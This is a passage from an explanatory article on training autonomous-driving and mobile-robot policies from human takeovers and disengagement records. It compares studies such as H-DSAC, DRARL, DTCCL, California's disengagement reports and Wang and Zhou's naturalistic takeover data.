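| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 80% | 0.65 |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 83% | 0.31 |

Human supervision greatly reduced collisions in training, as it did in the earlier MetaDrive experiments. In the tests, H-DSAC had about half as many collisions per drive as PVP, while the difference in success rate was within the variation between runs. Both methods label rejected actions with −1, so the comparison doesn't show what that label contributes. A version that gave +1 to the human's actions and no label to the rejected ones would have tested this.

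On the campus, the vehicle trained on one route and drove a second only in tests. Its sensors measured the distance to obstacles in 240 directions, and it received its position in the lane, the next 30 points on the route and instructions such as "turn left". It therefore had much less to learn from its surroundings than the Twizy, which used camera images.

Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours. The driver took over frequently during the first 10,000 steps, and the takeover rate then fell until about step 40,000. Around step 50,000, the researchers introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the rate rose sharply. It had fallen again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route without a takeover.

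The temporary rise makes the result more convincing because it shows that the driver was still willing to intervene when the vehicle drove badly. It also shows that takeover rates are comparable only under similar conditions. Someone who compared only the rates before and after the traffic appeared might have thought the policy had become worse.

In the tests, the vehicle completed the training route and yielded to a crossing pedestrian. On the other route, it passed an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through an intersection with heavy traffic. The results on the other route are better evidence than a repeat of the training route, but Li, Wang and colleagues don't report the length of the routes or the number of takeovers. They also didn't train the real vehicle with any other method, so the trial doesn't show whether H-DSAC's labels worked better than copying the driver.

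*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports even faster training, which took 15 minutes and used no reward. Two mobile robots learned two tasks, safe navigation and following a person, from human interventions and demonstrations.

### Counting interventions without training on them

*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) uses the number of interventions only as a test score for a wheeled robot trained by imitation. A person took control whenever the robot left a 400-metre route or collided. The other measures in the table also cover shorter routes, with pedestrians crossing the robot's path. Path efficiency combines success with how direct the route was.

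| Policy | Interventions over 400 m | Reached goal | Avoided pedestrian | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 19 | 55% | 18% | 0.46 |
| CityWalker, second version | 11 | 70% | 29% | 0.44 |
| MIMIC | 4 | 90% | 76% | 0.69 |

The policy with the fewest interventions was also the best on every other measure. However, one version of CityWalker had 42 per cent fewer interventions than the other, with almost the same path efficiency. Although the best policy needed only four interventions in 400 metres, it failed to avoid pedestrians in about a quarter of encounters.

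The result can also depend on how researchers measure interventions. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a study with a wheeled robot and a robot dog, reports both the share of the distance under human control and the number of interventions per distance. If one robot needs ten one-metre takeovers in a kilometre and another needs two 20-metre takeovers, the first has five times as many interventions, but the second travels four times as far under human control. A penalty at the start of each takeover would favour the second robot, while a penalty for every step under human control would favour the first.

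Small robots can sometimes learn without a supervisor. In *ReBound* (2026), a one-tenth-scale racing car learned on indoor tracks enclosed by hoses. It recovered from collisions automatically, so people only had to place it on the track and change its batteries. Researchers can let a car this small crash during training, so they have much less need for human takeovers to warn of collisions. The experiment used only one training run on each real track.

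### A supervisor who knows the car is learning

The people who supervised these trials knew that their interventions were training the machine. Supervisors who know this may take over early to correct a small mistake, or wait to see whether the policy can recover. Ordinary drivers have other reasons to intervene. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train offline on takeovers from production vehicles, and note in *Improving While Deployed* that drivers may take over too late or unnecessarily.

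Supervisors may also take over less often as a machine improves and they come to trust it. If a supervisor takes over in 80 per cent of awkward situations at first and 40 per cent later, the takeover rate halves even if the vehicle gets into as many of these situations. None of the trials with LaND, the Twizy or H-DSAC compares supervisors, so their results could depend on the habits of very few people.

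A researcher could check whether a driver's growing trust is lowering the takeover rate by saving the policy at several stages of training and having the driver supervise the saved versions in random order on the same route. If the driver doesn't know which version is in control, a lower takeover rate for the later ones is much more likely to reflect better driving. Independent records of hard braking and distances to other road users would help identify dangerous situations in which the driver didn't take over.

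To isolate the effect of a penalty on a real vehicle, the researcher would also need to compare runs with and without it. If each run took 2.8 hours, as on the campus roads, three runs of each version would take about 17 hours of supervised driving. The version without the penalty would need a task reward or human demonstrations to learn from.

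## Takeovers recorded on public roads

People who own cars with driver assistance take over from the system every day, and their cars can record these takeovers. There are far more of these recordings than there are from supervised trials, but the drivers weren't trying to teach the car anything. A developer who wants to train on the recordings first has to work out why each driver took over.

### Why drivers take over

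*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The vehicles had Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. In about two-thirds of the recordings the manufacturer's system was driving, and in the rest it was openpilot, open-source software from comma.ai. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the switch to manual control until ten seconds after. It contains video of the road ahead, the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and the position of any vehicle in front.

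Wang and Zhou sorted the recordings by what the driver did around the takeover. They used simple rules to find likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers then checked the video.

| Around the takeover, the vehicle | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to its lane or followed another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turned | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopped for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
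| Changed lane | 2,581 | 16% |
| Did something unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In 60 per cent of the recordings, the takeover coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a junction. A driver who takes the wheel to leave the main road is not correcting a mistake in lane keeping. If a developer applied the same penalty to all 16,446 takeovers, most of the penalties would be for manoeuvres like these.

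The 60 per cent is not the share of false interventions, though. Many Level 2 systems cannot stop at a red light, but a policy meant to drive through a city should, so the takeover would be a fair criticism of that policy. The other 38 per cent also includes takeovers that were not caused by a fault. The sorting is uncertain too. When the research team relabelled 325 recordings without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched the old ones in 79 per cent of cases.

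Wang and Zhou also screened 5,781 takeovers for signs of danger, such as hard braking or less than two seconds to a collision at the current speeds, and reviewed 749 of them. In 43 per cent of these the car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead, in 16 per cent it was on a sharp bend, and in 11 per cent another vehicle had suddenly cut in. The figure of 749 is not a count of dangerous failures either, because several criteria select the most extreme 2 per cent of takeovers, however mild, and several measure the driver's own reaction.

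In 97 of the 323 cases of rapid closing, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but was missing from the car's data, appeared there late or had the wrong position. Wang and Zhou can't tell which component was responsible. If the driving policy never received the vehicle as an input, penalising the policy for the takeover would not teach it to brake for the next vehicle.

Researchers can't measure the share of false interventions from recordings of takeovers, because a recording can't show what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone.

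### Braking later than a driver would

For cars approaching another vehicle, Wang and Zhou also tested whether takeovers depend on how the car drives. They used *looming*, which is the closing speed $c$ divided by the gap $s$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{c}{s}$$

A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 2 metres per second has a looming of 0.05 per second. Looming rises if the car closes faster or the gap gets shorter.

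They first needed a standard for how a person would have braked. From 822 cases in which the driver took over and then followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds, they fitted a model of the driver's acceleration:

$$a = -3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\Lambda$$

$v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The model uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car in the example would brake gently, at about 0.8 metres per second squared.

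Wang and Zhou then examined the period before the takeover. They started the model from the car's recorded state, let it drive for one second, and compared its looming with that of the real car. If the real car's looming is higher, they call the difference *excess looming*. In the example, a car that doesn't brake is 38 metres away after one second, and its looming is 2/38 = 0.053. Suppose the model has slowed by half a metre per second by then, since braking takes a moment to build up. Its gap is about 38.25 metres and its looming is 1.5/38.25 = 0.039, so the excess is about 0.013 per second.

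The main analysis covers 1,887 episodes in which a car began closing on another vehicle, 308 of which led to a disengagement within three seconds. For each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 31 per cent). This estimate controls for the car's speed, its closing speed, the looming and how quickly the looming was changing. The odds for the car in the example would be about 28 per cent higher than for a car that had braked like the model.

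This is good evidence that takeovers carry some information about the car's driving, though each one carries little. The median excess was only 0.0036 per second, which corresponds to an increase of about 7 per cent in the odds. Given one moment just before a disengagement and one that wasn't, Wang and Zhou's statistical model ranked the two correctly by risk 75.6 per cent of the time without excess looming and 76.5 per cent with it.

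The result is also an association. Wang and Zhou used different rules to select the episodes with and without a takeover, and the cars in the two groups were travelling at different speeds when they began to close the gap. The standard is average human braking, so a driver may have taken over because the car's style was unfamiliar rather than unsafe.

In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. The most dangerous moment therefore often comes while the human is driving. A policy that copies the human from the takeover onwards learns how to get out of a situation that earlier braking might have prevented.

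### California's first disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars with trained safety drivers have published counts of how often those drivers took over. California's testing rules required an annual report, and seven companies submitted the first reports on 1 January 2016. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018) compared these reports in *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*.

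Under the rule at the time, a company had to report a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Companies did not have to report routine switches, such as a driver taking over to park at the end of a test. Each company therefore had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety.

Lv and colleagues refer to the companies by letter, but their references identify them. The last column below follows from the other two.

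| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 261 | 57 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,739 | 1,031 | 1.7 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |

Tesla, the seventh company, reported no disengagements because it had not tested on public streets. A disengagement count is meaningless without the distance driven. Even with the distance, the companies are hard to compare because they drove on different kinds of road and some were testing much less mature systems.

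Lv and colleagues divide disengagements into passive ones, in which the system detects a failure and hands over control, and active ones, in which the driver takes over although the system has detected no failure. Based on their percentages, 272 of Google's 341 disengagements were passive and 69 were active. Software problems caused more than 80 per cent of the passive ones, and hardware caused 14 per cent. Software limitations caused more than 75 per cent of the active ones.

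The individual causes vary much more than those two labels suggest. One system mistook overhanging branches for an obstacle, one car moved uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle, and the vehicle controller failed in another. One driver took over to give a cyclist extra room, and several did so to avoid construction zones.

A penalty for getting too close to a parked car could teach a policy to keep its distance. A takeover caused by a controller failure, however, would have happened whatever the policy did. Penalising these takeovers does no harm if there is enough data, but with only a handful of them, the penalty lowers the value of whatever the car was doing at the time, which might have been good driving.

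The distance Google's cars drove per disengagement rose from 744 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to more than 2,800 a year later. Most of the improvement came from passive disengagements, whose rate fell by a factor of 5.6, while the rate of active ones only halved. Engineers can reduce passive disengagements this much by repairing the faults behind the system's own failures, without changing how the policy chooses its actions. Lv and colleagues treat miles per disengagement as a measure of the technology's maturity, which seems fair for a whole vehicle, but it is a much poorer measure of a driving policy.

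### Penalising a recording

The Twizy could try a different steering angle minutes after a takeover, but a policy that learns *offline*, from recordings alone, can't test other actions. Suppose a car holds its speed as a cyclist approaches a junction, and the driver takes over and brakes. A penalty lowers the estimated value of holding speed. The recording doesn't show what would have happened if the car had braked gently a second earlier or moved over to leave room, so the learner has to guess the value of both from other situations. This may be one reason the reinforcement learner that Kahn and colleagues trained on recorded sidewalk disengagements did so poorly.

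The penalty can become useless if cars save a recording only when someone takes over. In the earlier merging example, supervisors interrupted 20 per cent of forced merges and 1 per cent of patient ones. If the car makes 1,000 merges of each kind and saves them all, a penalty of $p$ points lowers the average value of forcing by $0.20p$ and that of waiting by $0.01p$, and the policy can learn from the difference. If the car saves only the merges that ended in a takeover, the developer has 200 forced merges and 10 patient ones. The penalty then lowers both averages by $p$, so it no longer favours waiting.

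So the developer also needs recordings of drives that nobody interrupted. For their statistics, Wang and Zhou took up to two uninterrupted approaches from the same drives for each takeover they studied. Ren and colleagues worked with production cars that save 30 seconds on either side of each takeover. The earlier part of such a recording usually shows ordinary driving, but it always comes from a drive in which the driver later took over.

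Rare events are another problem. If a policy has seen a cyclist rush across a junction only once, on a wet evening with a bus alongside, the penalty could just as easily teach it to avoid buses as cyclists. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with their method, DRARL. A policy trained on exact replays of disengagement recordings passed little more than half of the test scenes, even though these closely resembled the training scenes.

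When a driver reacts late, it is hard to tell which of the policy's earlier actions led to the takeover. Zhou and colleagues tried starting the training scenes at different moments before the takeover. The policy hardly improved when they started at the takeover itself, but starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

Some cars record the policy's plan as well as its actions, which helps a little in judging what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. The car in Ren and colleagues' study plans six seconds ahead, so a developer can check whether it was about to brake. But it makes a new plan ten times a second, and the intervention prevented later plans that might have corrected the first.

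### Five methods that train on takeovers

Five recent methods deal with these problems in different ways. Zhou and colleagues used disengagements from robotaxis, *DTCCL* used those from automated buses, and Ren and colleagues used those from production cars. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, designed their methods with road data in mind but used takeovers from a program in the CARLA simulator.

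None of the five reduces the reward for a takeover. The table shows what they do instead. The results come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Use of the takeover | Comparison policy | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Choose scenes for reinforcement learning | Passed 55% and 58% | Passed 82% and 81% |
| *DTCCL* | Copy the correction, separate safe scenes from unsafe ones | Score 51.5 | Score 69.7 |
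| Liu and colleagues | Copy the correction, then rank it above the policy's action | Score 61.8 | Score 71.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Copy the correction, add earlier warnings, then use reinforcement learning | Score 84.8 | Score 89.7 |
| Ren and colleagues | Rank possible drives, then copy the best | 75.3% success | 81.6% success |

*DTCCL* compares its policy with one that copied the recorded corrections directly, as do Ren and colleagues. Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues compare theirs with the same policy before it had any training on takeovers.

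### Sorting the takeovers first

DRARL's filter for casual takeovers detects surprising movements. It samples 1,000 predictions of where each road user could be one second later, which give a range of likely positions. If the real position has a probability below 0.01 per cent, the method treats that moment as the start of the takeover's cause.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each one as if a driver had casually taken over there. The filter found no cause for a takeover in 92.5 per cent of them, and in 99.7 per cent when it ignored everything more than 20 metres away. It therefore rarely detects a problem in ordinary traffic. The test doesn't measure how well the filter recognises real casual takeovers, which may happen in more unusual situations, or how common such takeovers are.

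Once the filter has found a cause, the researchers rebuild the scene in a simulator. The cyclist follows the recorded path until the surprising moment and in some runs then reacts to the car, so the policy trains on many versions of one event. The policy is rewarded as in an ordinary driving task, for speed, progress and avoiding collisions. The takeover determines which event is simulated but does not affect the reward.

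Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 scenes with a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and 100 with a vehicle cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5 per cent of these scenes.

| Start of the cause | Cyclist or pedestrian: passed | Collided | Cut-in: passed | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact replay) | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Random moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Moment found by the filter | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

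With a random starting moment, the policy collided with far fewer cyclists and pedestrians than after exact replay, but it passed fewer scenes, getting stuck in 39 per cent of all scenes. Counting only collisions would have made this look like an improvement. The full method never collided, passing 82 per cent of these scenes and getting stuck in the other 18 per cent.

*DTCCL* sorts its takeovers with a more direct test. It reconstructs each disengagement in a simulator, lets the original policy drive without a human, and keeps the 756 cases in which the policy repeatedly fails. This comes close to showing what would have happened without the takeover, though the result depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. The test also keeps failures that DRARL would discard, such as a plan to drive a bus through a red light.

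From each remaining case they create safe and unsafe variations, for example by removing an irrelevant vehicle or inserting a slow one directly ahead. The policy copies the human's corrections in the original scenes and the safe variations. A *contrastive* loss also trains the policy's internal description of the original scene to resemble that of the safe variation and differ from that of the unsafe one, so the policy learns from the unsafe scenes without needing a correct action for them.

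In tests on more than 2,500 scenes from past disengagements, the original policy had a combined score of 44.6, which rose to 51.5 after copying the corrections and 69.7 with the full method. (The abstract gives an improvement of 48.6 per cent, but these scores correspond to 35 per cent over direct copying or 56 per cent over the original policy.) The score for progress along the route rose from 41 to 75, so the buses didn't avoid trouble by driving more hesitantly. Adding the safe variations without the contrastive loss brought no improvement over direct copying, which suggests that the unsafe examples were important.

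### Ranking the correction above the mistake

A takeover gives a developer two actions for the same moment, the policy's and the human's. Liu and colleagues use this pair directly, so they don't have to decide how large the penalty for a takeover should be.

In the simulator, a rule-based program with exact data on every vehicle monitors the learned policy. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. Its takeovers lack many of the faults of human ones, such as those caused by tiredness or distraction. The steering rule can still produce false interventions, because the program and the policy may take different safe paths around a parked van.

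Training then alternates between two stages. In the first, the policy copies the program's driving during takeovers, together with the original training data. In the second, it learns to prefer the program's action $a_h$ to its own most likely action $a_p$ by reducing

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h) - \beta \log \pi(a_p) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants, both 0.1 here. ($\gamma$ is a margin in this formula, not a discount factor.) If the policy gives its own action a probability of 60 per cent and the program's 5 per cent, the loss is 0.88. As the two probabilities approach each other, it falls to 0.74. Once the program's action has become the most likely one, $a_h$ and $a_p$ are the same action and the loss stops changing.

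Liu and colleagues tested the two stages separately after one round of training, using 220 difficult routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. The benchmark's driving score combines the distance completed with deductions for violations.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Copying only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Ranking only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
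| Copying, then ranking | 65.9 | 34.9% |

Adding ranking after copying improved the result by 5 percentage points, or about 11 routes. Liu and colleagues explain that copying makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones enough. An intervention penalty is also meant to suppress bad actions, so the result supports using some form of negative signal. However, the policy with both stages also trained for longer, which could account for part of the gain.

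After four rounds, the policy completed 40.8 per cent of the routes. Its speed relative to the surrounding traffic hardly changed, so it had not become safer by driving more slowly.

A ranking applies only to the moment when both actions are available. It doesn't lower the value of the choices that led there, as a penalty can through the value estimates. Gao and colleagues address this differently. Their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes a camera image, writes a short statement of what to do and why, and then drives accordingly. There is no human correction for the second before the takeover, but the researchers know what is about to go wrong. They therefore train the model to write an urgent instruction at that point, such as to stop now to avoid a collision, but they don't specify the driving action.

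In the first round of training, these early warnings mainly gave the car more room. They increased the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but raised the driving score only from 86.7 to 87.3. Copying the takeovers had already raised the driving score from 84.8 to 86.2.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model further in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. The model lost reward for its distance from the expert's path and 30 points for each step at which it overlapped another vehicle, but again nothing for the takeover itself. This last stage increased the average time to collision to 8.16 seconds. Without the collision penalty, the same stage reduced it to 7.54 seconds, so penalising the harm directly evidently mattered here.

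The supervising program also takes over when the car is stuck in dense traffic, so some corrections teach it to move. Many simulated drivers rely on a fixed rule that pushes a stationary car forward after a while. With this rule switched off, the share of routes on which the car ran out of time fell from 12.4 per cent before training to 9.2 per cent after.

A policy trained only on failures can lose its ability to drive normally. Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover data from 10 to 100 per cent. Results were best at 20 per cent and worst at 100 per cent.

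### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues have the most realistic data of the five, with 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36 per cent of the raw recordings concerned navigation (such as missing a right turn), 34 per cent concerned lane changes and 22 per cent concerned obstacles.

The method creates better examples from late corrections by shifting them in time. If a driver began to brake three seconds after a given moment, the method also includes the same manoeuvre starting 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds after it. It discards a shifted path if the speed at its start differs from the car's actual speed by more than 5 metres per second, or the heading by more than 30 degrees. Some of the remaining paths still leave the road, because the car would turn before reaching the junction. The method therefore adds the 32 paths that the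 car's own policy proposes and three random variations of each.

A second network, the scorer, learns to rank all these candidates. In ordinary driving it learns to favour the candidate closest to what the car or driver actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson gets only a tenth of its usual weight, and another one is added. The scorer now also reduces

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{rec}} - \tilde{s}}\right)$$

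where $s_{\text{rec}}$ is its score for the recorded path and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. This lowers the score of the path that led to a takeover relative to the others. Of the five methods, this comes closest to an intervention penalty. It differs from one in that it judges a whole six-second path and has no fixed size in points of task reward.

The method doesn't filter out unnecessary takeovers beforehand, so these also lower the score of good driving. To limit the damage, it replaces the recorded path as the training example only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores better by a clear margin. It replaced 34 per cent of the examples in that period. When the researchers dropped both rules, it replaced 78 per cent and the policy did slightly worse.

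The tests used scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers, with computer-generated camera and laser-scanner data. Success meant passing automatic checks, mainly for collisions with vehicles, obstacles or kerbs. The original policy succeeded in 70.9 per cent of the 587 scenes, direct copying in 75.3 per cent and the full method in 81.6 per cent. In scenes where another vehicle cut in, direct copying succeeded slightly less often than the original policy (84.9 against 86.9 per cent). This difference of about five scenes may be chance, but it is what one would expect from copying drivers who braked late.

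Two versions of the scorer provide the most useful comparison for judging a negative signal. One learned only to match recorded driving, while the other also learned to mark down the paths that led to takeovers. The policy trained on the first version's choices succeeded in 77.2 per cent of 591 scenes, and the policy trained on the second's succeeded in 81.4 per cent, or about 25 more scenes. Few other experiments separate the two signals this well, and none of the others discussed here does so with takeovers by ordinary drivers. A third version treated the recorded path as better than the policy's own proposal, as Liu and colleagues do with their expert's actions, and reached only 76.3 per cent. That assumption is reasonable for a perfect expert in a simulator, but it seems to be a poor one for human drivers who react late.

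The results from the 25 scenes call for caution because the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs and the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths whatever the car does. So a vehicle behind won't slow down if the retrained car brakes earlier than the original did. The checks that Ren and colleagues list also might not reveal that a car had become too hesitant, because a car that stops without hitting anything passes a collision check.

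### What companies have made public

The companies reported the California figures themselves. Lv and colleagues analysed them independently of Google and Tesla, but had no separate record of the takeovers to check them against. The counts show how often drivers for Google's project, now Waymo, took over in 2014 and 2015, but they are not evidence of whether Waymo or Tesla penalises a policy for takeovers in training.

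Wayve, a British company that Kendall co-founded, ran the published experiment in which the Twizy lost its future reward at each takeover. The experiment used a research car on a private road in 2018, so it is not a reliable guide to how the company trains its policies today.

Chinese companies have recently published more about training on takeovers. Two of the researchers behind DRARL also work for the ride-hailing company Didi, and several of those behind *DTCCL* work for the vehicle manufacturer Dongfeng. Liu and colleagues include employees of a subsidiary of the carmaker Changan, and Ren and colleagues list a contact address at Changan. Gao and colleagues include employees of Xiaomi's car division. In all of these studies, the developers tested their own methods in simulated or reconstructed scenes.

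Ren and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could send policies trained this way to cars already on the road. Outside researchers could then check the benefit with the kind of recorder that Wang and Zhou used, which works without access to the manufacturer's software. They would compare the same drivers on the same roads before and after an update, and record hard braking and short times to collision as well as takeovers.
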